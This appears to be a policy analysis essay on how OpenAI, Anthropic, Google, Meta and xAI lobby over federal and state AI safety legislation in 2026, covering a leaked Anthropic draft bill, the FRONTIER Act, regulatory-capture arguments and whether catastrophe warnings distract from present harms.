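On September 9, in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. Lehane referred Congress back to the June plan and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for the government to have the power to block a release. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on qualified outside assessors, one on standards for AI auditors and one protecting children who use companion chatbots. He acknowledged that OpenAI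 had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

Altman told the Security Council two weeks later that companies should not train a model without a very strong case that people could control it. Under OpenAI's plan, the company would still decide whether that case was strong enough. OpenAI's request matches Altman's warning about concentrated power somewhat better. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the power of the laboratories, which now mostly set their own rules.

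### The draft bill that leaked

On October 16 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. These grounds leave out automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could halt one.

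Anthropic had also changed its request on state law. In June it urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Its draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also let companies pay their evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the result.

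Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, because the federal government found a way to do so in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, CNA reports. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives.

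Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress have deep reservations about a law that doesn't limit regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would settle for a weak compromise. The company then promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

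The FRONTIER Act has moved the other way. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, which makes it less likely that a light federal law will replace stricter state ones.

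### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's leaders ask for national rules while the company resists state ones. Hassabis proposed a US standards body to test frontier models, while Google opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts provisions. The positions are consistent if Google wants one national standard, but the proposal places no demands on Google until somebody creates the body.

Meta has mostly opposed binding rules. It fought SB 1047 and in July 2025 refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Zuckerberg's remedy for concentrated power is to give everyone an AI agent, which requires no new law.

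Musk supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI if it trained models above the bill's threshold, but xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on xAI's suit or a similar one from the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

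| Company | Danger its leader stresses | Rules requested or opposed | Who would bear the cost | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Loss of control, bioweapons, seizure of power | Wants outside tests, a power to block models and tighter chip controls | Large developers, including Anthropic; chip sellers | The public; Anthropic, if rivals must match its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, concentrated power | Wants national tests without a power to block, and one federal law in place of state ones | Taxpayers and large developers | The public, if the tests work; OpenAI, through uniform rules |
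| Google DeepMind | Misuse, loss of control | Wants a US-led standards body; Google opposed two state bills | Large developers, including Google | Companies able to pass the tests |
| Meta | Concentrated power | Opposed SB 1047, the EU code and compulsory delays | The public, if a released model proves dangerous | Meta and users of open-weight models |
| xAI | Human extinction | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI sued over Colorado's law | Large developers under SB 1047; people whom biased systems harm, without Colorado's law | The public under SB 1047; xAI, without Colorado's law |

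Companies and executives also spend money on elections. In September 2025 Meta announced a political group, backed by tens of millions of dollars, to support state candidates friendly to AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI personally helped finance Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Lehane now lists that act among the laws OpenAI has supported. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards.

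The White House accord of September 2026, which all five companies signed, also included a promise of internal controls. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Because companies with opposite views on binding rules could all sign it, their signatures reveal little about what each company fears.

### Testing the explanations on Anthropic

In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. His concern has also cost Anthropic money, both in its dispute with the Pentagon and in the Chinese-linked business it says it turned away. Sincere belief in the risks explains these facts better than commercial interest does.

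Some of Anthropic's other requests fit its commercial interests. Compulsory testing would push competitors to pay for the kind of safeguards Anthropic already pays for. Tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. One of the chip bills under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese developers from using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. But the controls would also hurt Nvidia, one of Anthropic's investors.

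The October draft is the strongest evidence of self-interest. Anthropic asked for less in private than it had in public, ten days before it published its share prospectus. The draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies would also have protected the company from another suspension like the one in June. Both choices could have innocent explanations. The June framework had already called for protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had good reason to want it after the administration blacklisted the company. Anthropic may also have softened the bill because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

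Anthropic's part in an earlier negotiation is harder to interpret. Newsquawk, citing unnamed sources quoted by Punchbowl, reported in July that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. A company might hold up a bill because it is too weak or too strict.

Anthropic's beliefs best explain which dangers it warns about, but self-interest or a low opinion of Congress better explains why its draft gave the government so little room to act on them.

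### Testing the explanations on Meta

Zuckerberg's calm about AI suits Meta's current business but predates it. In 2017, years before Meta released an open-weight language model, he called people who talk up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He has warned about concentrated power since at least 2024, but Meta was already giving models away by then, so warning against closed laboratories also helped him argue for Meta's approach.

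If Zuckerberg's emphasis followed Meta's interests, it would change with the company's position. But it stayed mostly the same while Meta turned away from open releases and then back to them. This consistency is weak evidence that he believes the argument for wide access, because he gave up nothing by making it while Meta's flagship stayed closed.

Meta gave something up by delaying Muse, but the reason Zuckerberg gave was not the concentration of power. None of Meta's requests to governments would limit the power of a company with billions of users. Self-interest therefore explains Meta's emphasis better than it explains Anthropic's.

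People also choose companies that fit their views, so a leader's warnings can match the company's interests without any calculation. Amodei founded a company around his fears about AI and found customers who value caution. Zuckerberg already had an advertising business when he formed his views on AI, so it is easier to suspect that the business shaped them.

### Regulatory capture

Some critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture say that large companies want heavy rules because small competitors can't afford them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's requests to California could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary.

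The proposals mostly spare small companies. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework apply only above high thresholds, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue would usually have no obligations under either. The burden begins when a company crosses the threshold, where Khan compares the tests to a tollbooth. If compliance cost $50 million a year, an invented figure, a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.15%, based on its revenue rate in the first half of 2026.

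Anthropic's framework would let the agency restrict a model already in use, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A cautious agency would have to stop such a model before its release, which would hurt Meta more than Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't want this, and Lehane wrote that frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

Other critics fear that companies will write light rules to keep out heavier ones. This charge has better support, because OpenAI's evaluator couldn't stop a release and Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules while setting a high bar for federal action. Khan thinks the companies' most lasting influence would come through the tests themselves. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies, and whoever defines dangerous self-improvement decides which models count as dangerous. She proposes publishing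 the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. She adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government staff could do the assessments instead of private firms.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru and other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, false information and lost privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this claim into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects would then distract from the harm AI is doing now.

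Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these steps. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries too, where they usually played risks down, as tobacco companies did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks, but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. Attention isn't fixed either, since interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They accept that some trade-offs may exist, because cleaning biased training data might do little to prevent a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks.

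Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, before companies offered Congress detailed plans. A critic could reply that attention to one AI risk may not reduce attention to others, but Congress has time for few AI laws, so the subject of the first one matters. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan defines safety as protection from the most extreme dangers and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job loss. She calls this defensible but convenient for the company.

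Other evidence weakens the reply. The original version of the FRONTIER Act already left generally applicable law and protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI endorsed a child safety bill in the same post in which it called for national rules. Saeri and colleagues found that large companies write far more about discrimination than about loss of control in their own documents. xAI didn't need a distraction to oppose a Colorado law on present harms, because it challenged the law in court.

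Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own purposes. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Around the same time, Meta was opposing rules on catastrophic risk.

### Why a convenient warning can still be true

A warning is weaker evidence when it benefits the company giving it, though the danger may still be real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. An executive whose business benefits from the warning would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the executive had nothing to gain and would give the warning only 10% of the time when the danger was not real,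 the estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

If an executive would give a warning whether or not it was true, the warning adds no information, and the listener's estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall. To learn more, the listener needs evidence from people who don't profit from the answer, such as the British government's tests of Mythos. Reassurances should be treated with the same caution, so Zuckerberg's confidence that people can manage biological risk is weaker evidence because Meta wants to release open models.

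Whether a company's proposed rule would work is also a separate question from whether its warning is right. Amodei may be right that people could lose control of AI even if the bill his company showed Congress was too weak to prevent that.
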